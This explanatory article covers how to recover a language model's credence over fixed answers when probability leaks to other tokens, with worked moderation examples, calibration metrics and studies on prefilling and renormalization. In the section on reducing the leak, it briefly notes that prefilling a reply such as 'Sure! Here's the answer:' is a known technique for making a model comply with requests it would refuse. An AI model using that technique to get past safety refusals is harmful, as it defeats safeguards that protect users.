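# Recovering a language model's credence when probability mass leaks outside the answer options

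## What is a credence over fixed answers, and what does it mean for probability to leak?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. People use such models to choose among fixed answers, for example to decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, which of four exam options is correct, or whether another AI system's output is dangerous. The answer alone is often not enough. A moderation team that removes some posts automatically and sends others to a human reviewer needs a number for how much confidence each answer deserves.

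A credence is a degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that an answer is true. The credences over a fixed list of answers, called the option set, should sum to 1 when exactly one of the answers is true. A language model's probabilities instead sum to 1 over its whole vocabulary, so some of the probability falls on text that is none of the answers. Recovering a credence requires deciding what to do about that share.

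### From a prompt to probabilities

A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which refines the representation of how the tokens relate to one another. The last step matters most here, and Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, set it out for non-specialists. The final layers produce one real number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary; a higher logit marks a likelier continuation. The softmax formula then converts the logits $x_i$ into probabilities:

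$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values sum to 1. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits and the temperature $T$, which the user sets. With $T = 1$, a token whose logit is 1.1 higher than another's is about three times as probable. Values of $T$ below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. To generate text, the software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again.

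An evaluator can measure a credence without sampling any replies. She asks her question, requests one of the options as the reply, and reads the probabilities at the position where the reply would begin. She must add up the probabilities of each option's variants, because "Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a leading space are different tokens. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, went through the 100 most probable tokens, ignored spaces and capitals, and added up the probabilities of those that matched "yes" or "no". Adding up variants can change which option ranks first. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives an example in which an option with two variants at 0.25 each ranks above an option with one variant at 0.40, even though a model that always writes its most probable token would write the latter.

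### Option mass and leaked mass

The total probability on the recognized forms of the options is the option mass. One minus the option mass is the leaked mass.

Suppose a moderator asks a model whether a message is harmful, Yes or No. At the first position of the reply, Yes has probability 0.10 and No has 0.30, so the option mass is 0.40. All other tokens together have the remaining 0.60, which is the leaked mass.

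Real cases can be far more lopsided than this. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension item, including its closing instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of 100 readers would get the item right, allowing only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 as replies. On one item, Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, put almost all its probability on "A". The five permitted numbers together received about 5 parts in a trillion. When allowed to write freely, the model first answered the quoted question with "A", then gave its forecast, "50", on the next line. Ordinary scoring code reads only the first position, divides each of the five tiny probabilities by their sum, and returns a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts of this kind were no better than chance at identifying the items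 the reader got right.

Guo and colleagues call it "collapse" when the median option mass over a set of items falls below 0.5. A set of prompts like the moderator's would qualify. But the 0.60 measures only how much probability fell outside the options. A token outside the options could be a stray line break, a refusal, or the first word of a sentence that ends in a clear verdict.

Typed decision models, a newer kind of system, cannot leak probability because they score only the options the caller supplies and return a distribution over those. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits these models and notes that an ordinary language model's option probabilities sum to at most one, with any remaining probability assigned to other text.

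### One message, four credences

What credence in "harmful" should the moderator take away? Four methods are in use, and nothing forces them to agree. (The figures below beyond 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 are invented, but they are compatible with one another.)

- Renormalization divides each option's probability by the option mass. It turns 0.10 and 0.30 into 0.25 and 0.75, so the credence in harm is 0.25.
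- A calibration layer is a function that the evaluator fits on labelled examples, so that the model's scores map to probabilities closer to the observed frequencies. If the fit shows that the model's log-odds are twice as extreme as they should be, halving them moves 0.25 to 0.37.
- Sampling frequency is the share of complete replies that end in a given option. If 2 of 20 replies open with Yes, 6 open with No, and 9 of the 12 that open some other way go on to conclude that the message is harmful, the credence is 11/20, or 0.55.
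- A verbalized estimate is a probability that the model writes out as text. The moderator asks how likely it is that the message is harmful, the reply is "70%", and the credence is 0.70.

A rule that removes any message scoring above 0.5 would leave this one up if it used the estimate from renormalization or the calibration layer, but would take it down if it used the sampling estimate or the stated figure. *Beyond Calibration* states more generally that "an LLM has no single probability for an answer."

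### What is the number a probability of?

Some of this disagreement comes from confusion about which quantity to estimate. The 0.10 on Yes is the chance that the reply starts with that token, but it is easily misread as the chance that the message is harmful or as the share of people who would call it harmful. These three quantities can differ even for a perfect model.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads, say, 60% of the time. A model that imitates text will write "heads" as often as writers do in similar passages, which may be more than 60% of the time, since people favour the word. A model meant to predict the toss correctly should write "heads" every time, because always choosing the likelier side gives the most correct predictions. Only a model meant to report the chance itself should produce 0.6.

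First-token probabilities can also be used to estimate public opinion. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses those over answer letters to represent how a country's population would respond to a survey. That is a legitimate use, but even a correct population share is not a credence. In Wagner and Abend's example, if 10% of people believe the Earth is flat, a model with access to the evidence should still not give that claim a probability of 10%. The difference matters in practice for the moderator, because a message can break the written policy beyond doubt even when only six in ten raters notice.

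*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of probability that an evaluator can attach to a model's answer. One example is the paper's question "What is 952 – 55?" with the answer "897".

- The answer logit is the normalized log-probability of the string "897" itself.
- The indirect logit comes from a follow-up. The evaluator appends "True/false:" to the question and answer and reads the log-probability of "True".
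- The verbalized probability is a confidence that the model writes after its answer, such as "61%" or "medium".

The distinction matters most when a question has several right answers. One of their test questions asks for any prime number below 208. There are 46, so a model that knew every prime could spread its probability evenly and give each about 2%. The answer logit would then suggest near-total doubt about a correct answer. The indirect logit and the verbalized probability avoid this problem because they concern the claim, not its wording. Yes/No questions suffer less from it, though probability can still be split among "Yes", "Sure" and "It is harmful".

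How closely a token probability relates to truth also depends on training. A base model is trained only to predict text, which rewards matching the distribution of what comes next. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. It rewards individual responses rather than the distribution over them, so without a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the top-rated response. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to make the model work through a problem in text before it answers. The first token of the reply is then often the start of the working, which is one way the moderator's 0.60 can arise.

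Wagner and Abend conclude that the common complaint that instruction-tuned models are overconfident is a category error, because response probabilities were never supposed to equal the chance of being right. This is a sound warning about what training aims at, but it doesn't justify discarding token probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points to strong evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are typically calibrated, and on a multiple-choice question the distribution over A, B, C and D is often a usable forecast. An evaluator can check whether a given model's token probabilities track the truth.

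### Does the model have a credence to recover?

"Recovering" a credence implies that the model has one. Keeling and Street defend three claims about such credences. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, not as shorthand for token statistics. Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual measurement techniques may not track them, in which case most published attributions are false.

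Keeling and Street consider several rules for deriving a credence from output probabilities and reject each one. The moderator's figures illustrate the rules well. The first sets the credence equal to the probability of "Yes", which is 0.10, but "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm. The second adds the synonyms, but affirmation and denial still don't sum to 1, because the model gives some probability to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The third, renormalization, divides by the total for affirmation and denial, which gives 0.25. It ignores "triangle" because that word expresses no attitude to the question, but it also discards "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure", which do express one. If "Yes" has 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious formula for combining how likely each word is with how much confidence it conveys. Rewording the question also shifts the probabilities. *Are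 language models rational?* (2024) describes the same obstacle more briefly: the model's probabilities "concern the next token, not the strength of belief."

Li and colleagues measured this inconsistency by asking Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities of "yes" should sum to 1. With renormalized first-token probabilities, the sum was off by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. With verbalized probabilities, the average error was 0.122. The error was 0.064 for Jev, a typed decision model that cannot leak probability, so removing the leak does not by itself make credences coherent.

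However, a stable quantity that behaves like a degree of belief seems to underlie strong models' answers, at least for yes-or-no questions, although any single way of measuring it is noisy. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred a single number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons; weaker models did much worse.

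An evaluator doesn't need a theory of machine belief to use a model's credence. She can treat the credence as the output of a fixed procedure (this model, this prompt, this temperature, this way of reading the answer) and test that output against what turns out to be true. That is enough for content moderation, but not for determining whether a model is honest about its own confidence. As Lin and colleagues point out, a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs.

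### How to tell a good credence from a bad one

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the frequencies of the outcomes. If it gives each of ten messages a credence of 0.7 of being harmful and seven turn out to be harmful, it is calibrated on those ten. Brom stresses that calibration is a property of groups of predictions; it does not show the moderator which three messages were harmless.

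Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9 and four of them are right, a gap of 0.1. The other five have confidence 0.6 and two are right, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.15. Small samples inflate the ECE. With five answers at 0.9, the accuracy can be 0.8 or 1.0 but never 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated model shows a gap.

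The Brier score is the average squared distance between the credence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. If the moderator's message is harmful, the renormalized credence of 0.25 scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 and the stated 0.70 scores 0.09. If it is harmless, the scores are 0.06 and 0.49. Brom's version sums over all the options, which doubles these figures for a Yes/No question. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report does best on average. When the true chance is 0.25, the expected score is 0.19 for reporting 0.25 and 0.25 for reporting either 0 or 0.5.

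Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on addition and subtraction to produce verbalized and indirect logit probabilities, then used this score to compare them with the untrained answer logit. On questions with several right answers, verbalized probabilities did best, scoring 0.22 against 0.34 for the indirect logit and 0.37 for the answer logit. On multiplication and division, the answer logit did better than verbalized probabilities, scoring 0.10 against 0.16.

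AUROC measures ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two correct answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer has higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

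Even perfect calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or vice versa. Suppose 20 of 100 messages are harmful, and a screener gives each message a credence that it is harmful. If it gives every message 0.20, its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because every harmful message ties with every harmless one. A second screener gives the harmful messages 0.6 and the harmless ones 0.1. Its calibration error is 0.16, but it ranks the messages perfectly and has a better Brier score, 0.04 against 0.16 for the first screener. Google PAIR's *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* gives a similar example with weather. Where it rains on half of all days, a constant forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

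Language models can have a version of this problem. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that when a model's confidence scores collapse into a narrow range that happens to match its average accuracy, the ECE stays low even though the scores no longer distinguish good answers from bad. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 0.95 to every answer would pass a calibration test, but the moderator couldn't use its scores to choose which messages a person should check.

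## Where does the missing probability go, and how much of it is there?

The moderator's model puts 0.60 of its probability on tokens other than Yes and No. Whether that 0.60 holds any evidence about the message depends on how the replies would have continued. Leaked mass can be any of the following:

- Another spelling of an option, such as "YES" or "Yes" with a leading space. All of it is evidence for that option, and it leaked only because the evaluator's list of recognized forms was too short.
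- A synonym, such as "Harmful" for Yes. It counts towards the option too, once someone has decided which words match which option.
- The opening of a sentence that names an option later, such as "This" in "This is a threat, so yes". The evidence comes further on in the reply.
- A refusal, such as "I can't help with that". It shows that the topic set off the model's safety training but gives no verdict. It could still be weak evidence of harm if the model refuses harmful messages more often than harmless ones, which the moderator can check on messages she has already labelled.
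- A judgment that no option fits, such as "That depends on who sent it". It counts against the option set as a whole, and credences that must sum to 1 over Yes and No would hide it.
- A failure to follow the format, such as a continuation of the message that the moderator quoted. It has no bearing on either option.

The first words of a longer reply are easy to mistake for noise. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes the mass outside the answer letters as whitespace, punctuation and the first words of reasoning. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a number from 0 to 100 and found that "Given", "The" and "And" tended to appear when the numbers had lower probability.

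The opener carries little information about the verdict, at least in heavily post-trained models. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens and then let them finish. Gemma4-31B-it gave its most probable opener 99.5% of the probability, about three million times as much as the twentieth, but its accuracy was almost the same whichever one it started with. In a base model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most probable opener to 55% with the twentieth.

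Model families also differ in what they write before or instead of an option letter. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied small chat models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama2 models always began with a space token and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was the second or third token. In the full replies, Llama2 often refused to answer, Mistral tended to claim that no listed answer was correct, and Gemma rarely answered outside the options. Llama2-7b-Chat refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios, but its first-token probabilities would still have given a letter for each.

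The collapse that Guo and colleagues found in Qwen3 was a format failure. An answer letter came first in 58 of 60 prompts even when the notes were about an unrelated passage, so the "A" in the case described earlier probably didn't depend on the note that gave the answer to the quoted question. Deleting the quoted question's closing instruction removed the letter on all three Qwen3 models.

### How much leaks

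Müller and colleagues measured option mass for 20 open-weight models on 25,316 multiple-choice questions, using four prompts with three worked examples each. The options were the letters A to D. The table shows the average option mass for base models, instruction-tuned models (trained further to follow requests) and reasoning models.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
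| Instructions, then "Correct Answer:" | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| No instructions, then "The correct answer is" | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Instructions, then "The label of the correct answer choice is" | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Instructions, with the answer between tags | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.002 |

The questions were the same in every row, so doubt about the answers cannot explain the differences. Base models did best when the letter was the natural end of a plain sentence, which suits a model that has only learned to continue text. Instruction-tuned models did best when the prompt told them to reply with a letter. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. With the third prompt, Mistral-Nemo-Base had no letter among its 20 most probable tokens on 12,574 questions, which never happened with the other three prompts.

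Müller and colleagues concluded that option mass, the total probability a model puts on the answer letters, mostly reflects how well the model has understood the task. They had thought that low option mass might indicate general uncertainty. A moderator who read the 0.60 as "the model is 60% unsure" would make the mistake they warn against.

The reasoning models' figures come from the position after the reasoning, where the answer letter should appear, so the opening words of the reasoning can't account for this leak. Müller and colleagues attribute it to some models losing track of the required format after several thousand tokens of reasoning, and others reaching the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer.

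The most extreme case was gemma-3-27b-pt, a base model. No answer letter appeared among its top 20 tokens on any of the 25,316 questions, under any of the four prompts. The software returned only those 20 tokens, so there were no letter probabilities to renormalize, and Müller and colleagues left the model out of their calibration analysis. Constrained decoding, which forbids every token that cannot lead to an allowed answer, eliminated the model's invalid answers but did not improve its grasp of the task. Müller and colleagues point out that forcing the format on a model that hasn't understood the question gives answers that are valid in form but may be wrong or unrelated to the question.

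### Surface form competition

The first theory of leakage concerned synonyms. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) argued in *Surface Form Competition* that different strings for the same concept compete for a fixed amount of probability, so a correct option can lose to a wrong one. In one of their examples, a human wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A language model may well favour "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and any probability it gives "Bathtub" is unavailable to "Whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but preferred "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

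*What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) illustrates the problem with the question "Who barks?" and the options "dog" and "cat". A model gives "dog" 0.3, "puppy" 0.3 and "cat" 0.4, so "cat" is the higher-scoring option even though 0.6 of the probability is on words for dogs. Renormalizing over the two options gives "cat" 0.57 and doesn't correct the error.

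Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, turned the idea into a formula. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the option set, $x$ the prompt, and $\mathcal{G}_\ell$ the set of all strings that mean the same as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. The amount of surface form competition is the probability that the options lose to their synonyms:

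$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \bigl( P(\mathcal{G}_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \bigr)$$

Nobody can compute SFC exactly, because that would require listing every string that means "whirlpool bath". Wagner and Abend similarly object that grouping answers by meaning handles simple cases, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads", but is hard to generalize. However, the synonyms can't hold more than the leaked probability, so SFC lies between 0 and that amount.

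That gives a simple test. In the worst case, all the leaked mass consists of synonyms of the runner-up. Leaked mass therefore cannot change the top answer if

$$1 - \text{option mass} < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{runner-up})$$

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35. Adding the remaining 0.10 to "puddle" would bring it only to 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would still be the most probable answer.

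The moderator's message fails the test because the leaked mass is 0.60 and the gap between No and Yes is only 0.20. If the leaked mass is divided between the two options, Yes overtakes No when it gets more than two thirds of that mass. With only two options, a message passes the test exactly when the leading option has more than half of all the probability, and No has only 0.30.

Even when an item passes the test, so that the leak can't change the answer, the leak can still change the credence. Renormalization gives "whirlpool bath" 0.61, but if the leaked 0.10 consists of synonyms, the option's true share could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. Someone who acts only on credences above 0.6 would still need to know where the leak went.

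Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction that doesn't require a list of synonyms. They divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral stub such as "? the answer is:", so that a phrase is not penalized for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on the science benchmark OpenBookQA from 33% to 58%, but lowered accuracy on an easier set of science questions from 74% to 63%. The resulting ratios can exceed 1, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, so they can rank options but are not credences.

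### When the first token and the full answer disagree

Using letters as options removes most synonyms, but openings and refusals remain. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how much these mattered for the chat models of the time in *My Answer is C*. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its full reply, which they identified with a trained classifier. On public-opinion questions, the two differed 66% of the time for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused part of the disagreement, but a considerable share was unrelated to safety.

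On MMLU, the smaller model's first-token answer disagreed with the answer in its full reply 51% of the time. It scored 41.0% when graded on full replies and 34.9% on first tokens. These models are old, so the rates should not be applied to current ones. The cause remains, however, because any method that ranks only the option tokens ignores replies that begin some other way, however many there are.

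Sometimes the option mass itself is wrong because it includes probability from replies that use an option token to mean something else. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) calls this misinterpretation and gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". The first token is a valid option, but "A" is just an article, and the model chooses C. The moderator faces the same risk with No, since "No doubt this is a threat" would add to the probability of No. Neither the option mass nor the Wiegreffe test can detect this, because both rest on the assumption that an option token stands for its option.

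Cappelletti and colleagues looked for misinterpretation by counting the different tokens that followed a valid first letter. There should be few, because a model that is choosing an option should stop after the letter or add a full stop. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, their figures imply about 42 different second tokens.

### Ways to reduce the leak

Output prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. Cappelletti and colleagues began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and then read the probabilities of the next token. The model continues from the inserted words as if it had generated them. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Prefilling can therefore suppress refusals as well as other text that doesn't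 answer the question.

The table gives their MMLU results without and with prefilling. The first column of figures is the share of questions on which the most probable token was an option letter, which is related to option mass but not the same. Accuracy is based on ranking only the letters. Calibration error is a variant of ECE whose bins adapt to the data.

| Model | Top token is a letter | Accuracy | Calibration error |
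|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 63.1% → 68.4% | 0.206 → 0.129 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 68.9% → 69.1% | 0.246 → 0.213 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 65.1% → 66.0% | 0.173 → 0.164 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 76.4% → 79.7% | 0.187 → 0.167 |

Prefilling also cut the number of different second tokens for Llama-3.1-8B from about 42 to about 5, so misinterpretation probably became rarer. Using the prompt to ask for only a letter was less reliable. It lowered Ministral-8B's MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0%, while prefilling raised it to 63.9%.

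Accuracy improves much less than adherence to the answer format. Llama-3.1-8B already had 63% accuracy when its most probable token was an answer letter less than a tenth of the time. The relative probabilities of the letters carried information about the correct answer even where the model would have written something else.

Prefilling can also fail. On a benchmark of social reasoning, it reduced Mistral-Nemo-12B's share of valid first tokens from 56.5% to 53.9%. It also lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy on a set of moral stories from 77.5% to 64.3%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which asked models to choose a number, reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct with a prefilled reply gave valid numbers less than 0.0001 of the probability. The option mass needs to be measured again after any such change.

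Prefilling an answer at the start of a reasoning model's reply would skip the reasoning, so Müller and colleagues put theirs after the reasoning. Because Magistral-Small often reasoned without stopping, they cut its reasoning off, added a sentence saying that it should now give a single letter, and read the next token. Invalid answers fell from 8,604 to 123.

The older remedy is to include worked examples in the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models from the GPT-3 era and found that a single example with lettered choices brought option mass close to 100% for all of them. With two examples, the instruction-tuned models passed the test above on at least 95% of questions. But a model may copy an example's content along with its format. When Wang, Ma and colleagues used a dummy example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat.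 When the prompt had no example but told the model to start with a letter, the method chose C 32% of the time.

### Why more option mass does not always mean better answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues separated knowledge of the format from knowledge of the answer by showing models the choices without the question. On MMLU, this raised average option mass from 0 to 67%, while accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question then raised accuracy by 12 percentage points but option mass by only 3. A model can learn which strings are allowed from the choices alone, but it needs the question to choose among them.

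The rank correlation between option mass and accuracy across prompts also depended on the model. On MMLU, it was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, and −0.84 for GPT-3 curie, a base model. Curie did best when the prompt had only the question, without a list of choices. That prompt was the closest to its training and had the lowest option mass. Picking the prompt with the highest option mass could therefore lead to worse answers, especially from a base model, so evaluators should compare prompts on questions whose answers they know.

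### How to diagnose a leak

The surest way to find out what leaked is to let the model finish its replies and read them.

1. Record the leaked mass for every item, together with the most probable tokens outside the options. Belem and colleagues kept it in a separate bin, labelled −1, instead of spreading it over the permitted numbers. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* follows the more common practice of setting the other tokens aside and renormalizing, which removes the warning sign.
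2. Compare the leaked mass with the gap between the top two options. Where the leak is smaller, it can't change the answer, though it can still change the credence.
3. Sample full replies to the original prompt, without prefilling or constrained decoding. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens in 5% of replies. A cheaper check is to continue once from each of the likeliest leaking tokens, but one continuation per token can miss a split verdict.
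4. Label each reply with the option it settles on, or as a refusal, "no option fits", "don't know" or off-task. Wang, Hu and colleagues used almost the same scheme. Include replies that open with an option, since that is where misinterpretation hides. Simple text matching is a poor labeller: in Wang, Ma and colleagues' tests it was right 55% of the time, against 99% for a model fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies.
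5. Add spellings, synonyms and resolved openings to the options they support. Keep refusals and "no option fits" as separate outcomes. If many replies are off-task, rewrite the prompt and discard the numbers.

In the moderator's sample, 9 of the 12 replies that opened with neither Yes nor No concluded that the message was harmful, so three quarters of the leaked 0.60 goes to Yes. That brings Yes to 0.55, the sampling estimate. If the other three had been refusals, No would have stayed at 0.30 and 0.15 would have belonged to neither option. With only 12 replies, the standard error on the 0.55 is about 0.08, so she needs more samples to tell whether the message is above her threshold of 0.5.

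## What does renormalizing assume, and when is it wrong?

Sampling replies and reading them takes time, so many evaluators instead divide each option's probability by the option mass. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) is typical in that it renormalizes over the answer letters, picks the letter with the highest renormalized probability, and uses that probability as the model's confidence.

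For the moderator's message, renormalizing gives Yes 0.25 and No 0.75, although the replies she sampled leaned towards Yes. Dividing by the option mass assumes that the leaked 0.60 would have split between Yes and No in the same 1:3 ratio.

### The guess inside the division

Write $p_i$ for the probability of option $i$, $m$ for the option mass and $L = 1 - m$ for the leaked mass. Renormalization reports

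$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{m} = P(\text{reply opens with option } i \mid \text{reply opens with an option})$$

Renormalizing keeps only the replies that open with an option and measures how they split among the options. A pollster does the same when she drops undecided voters. If 10% favour a measure, 30% oppose it and 60% are undecided, she reports 25% in favour and 75% opposed, which is right only if the undecided voters eventually split one to three as well.

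Constrained decoding gives the same number when every option is a single token. Forbidding all other tokens leaves a softmax over the options' logits alone. The sum over the whole vocabulary, $Z$, cancels:

$$\frac{p_i}{m} = \frac{e^{x_i}/Z}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{x_j}/Z} = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{x_j}}$$

The right-hand side contains no logits from outside the option set, so the result is the same whether the leaked 0.60 of probability consists of refusals, line breaks or sentences that end in "so yes".

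To bring the leak back in, imagine that every reply runs to its end, and let $r_i$ be the share of the leaked mass that would settle on option $i$. The full credence adds up both routes to that option:

$$c_i = m\,q_i + L\,r_i = p_i + L\,r_i$$

Subtracting this from $q_i$ gives the error of renormalization:

$$q_i - c_i = L\,(q_i - r_i)$$

The error from renormalizing is the amount of leaked mass multiplied by the difference between how the leaked and visible mass split among the answers. It is zero only if nothing leaks or if both split the same way, however large the leak. A small leak causes little error even when it splits very differently.

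The moderator's 12 leaked replies divided 9 to 3, but a sample that small is consistent with a range of splits. Suppose the true split sends 0.50 of the leaked 0.60 to Yes and 0.10 to No. The credence in Yes is then 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. Renormalizing gave 0.25, which is too low by 0.35, as the formula gives: 0.60 × (0.25 − 0.83) = −0.35. The two values fall on opposite sides of a removal threshold of 0.5, so the error would change the verdict.

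If she knows nothing about the leak, $r_i$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so all she can say is

$$p_i \le c_i \le p_i + L$$

The interval is 0.10 to 0.70 for Yes and 0.30 to 0.90 for No. The test from Wiegreffe and colleagues for whether synonyms could change the top answer is a special case. An item passes when the leading option's interval lies entirely above the runner-up's. The moderator's item fails because its intervals overlap from 0.30 to 0.70.

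Some of the leak may belong to no option. If 0.15 of it is refusals and the rest goes to Yes, she can leave Yes at 0.55 and No at 0.30, or rescale over the replies that choose an option, which raises Yes to 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. Both figures for Yes will always fall inside the interval, because rescaling can't raise an option above the value it would have if it received the whole leak, or lower it below the value it would have if the other options received the whole leak.

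The interval depends on the visible tokens meaning what they appear to mean. If some of the 0.30 on No comes from replies that begin "No doubt this is a threat", the lower bound for No is too high and the upper bound for Yes is too low.

### Which leaks split differently

There is little reason to expect the leaked probability to split between the answer options in the same proportions as the visible probability. When it leaks to synonyms, the split depends partly on vocabulary, because a label with many everyday equivalents loses more probability than one with few. When it leaks to sentence openings, the split may depend on the message being judged. A model might answer a plainly harmless message with a bare "No" and start a sentence only when there is something to explain, in which case replies that open with "This" would lean towards Yes. The moderator's sample has this pattern. The answer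 was Yes in 2 of the 8 direct replies and in 9 of the 12 others.

Renormalizing is safer when the probability leaks through format failures. If the model continues the quoted text, that continuation contains no verdict, so dropping it loses nothing. But the probability left on the answer options must still carry some information. In the Qwen3 forecasts that Guo and colleagues studied, the options held only a few parts in a trillion of the probability, and renormalizing it gave forecasts no better than chance.

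Leaked probability can also belong almost entirely to replies that give an answer later. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Replies tended to open with words such as "The" or "Let". Looking for the answer letter only at the start of the reply gave an average accuracy of 0.142, compared with 0.796 for prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. Searching the same replies for a final answer, stated several sentences in, recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy. Appending "Final answer:" to the reasoning and allowing only a letter to follow recovered slightly more than all of it. Renormalizing the first-token probabilities after such a prompt therefore measures only the few replies that skipped the requested reasoning.

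Renormalizing works well when the model follows the answer format. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* compared renormalized letter probabilities with 100 sampled replies per prompt for four models answering survey questions. The average similarity was 0.980, where 1 means identical distributions, and the weakest model averaged 0.960. Each prompt asked for a single letter and included three worked examples, so probably little mass leaked outside the options, leaving little room for the two methods to differ. The result therefore supports renormalizing when $L$ is small, but it doesn't show that a large leak would have split among the options in the same proportions.

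### Raw probabilities are usually worse

The simplest alternative is to use the raw probability, which makes the credence in Yes 0.10. Müller and colleagues, who traced low option mass mainly to models' poor grasp of the task, plotted calibration for both raw and normalized probabilities on four sets of multiple-choice questions and found the raw ones misleading. For example, normalizing markedly improved the calibration of the base model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base on all four sets.

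Arithmetic explains much of this. With the prompt in that comparison, base models gave the four letters a combined probability of 0.24 on average. The top letter can't exceed the combined probability, so average raw confidence is at most 0.24. If such a model is right 80% of the time, its raw ECE is at least 0.56, even if the letters' relative probabilities are perfect. Instruction-tuned models averaged 0.99 with the same prompt, so whether to renormalize hardly matters for them.

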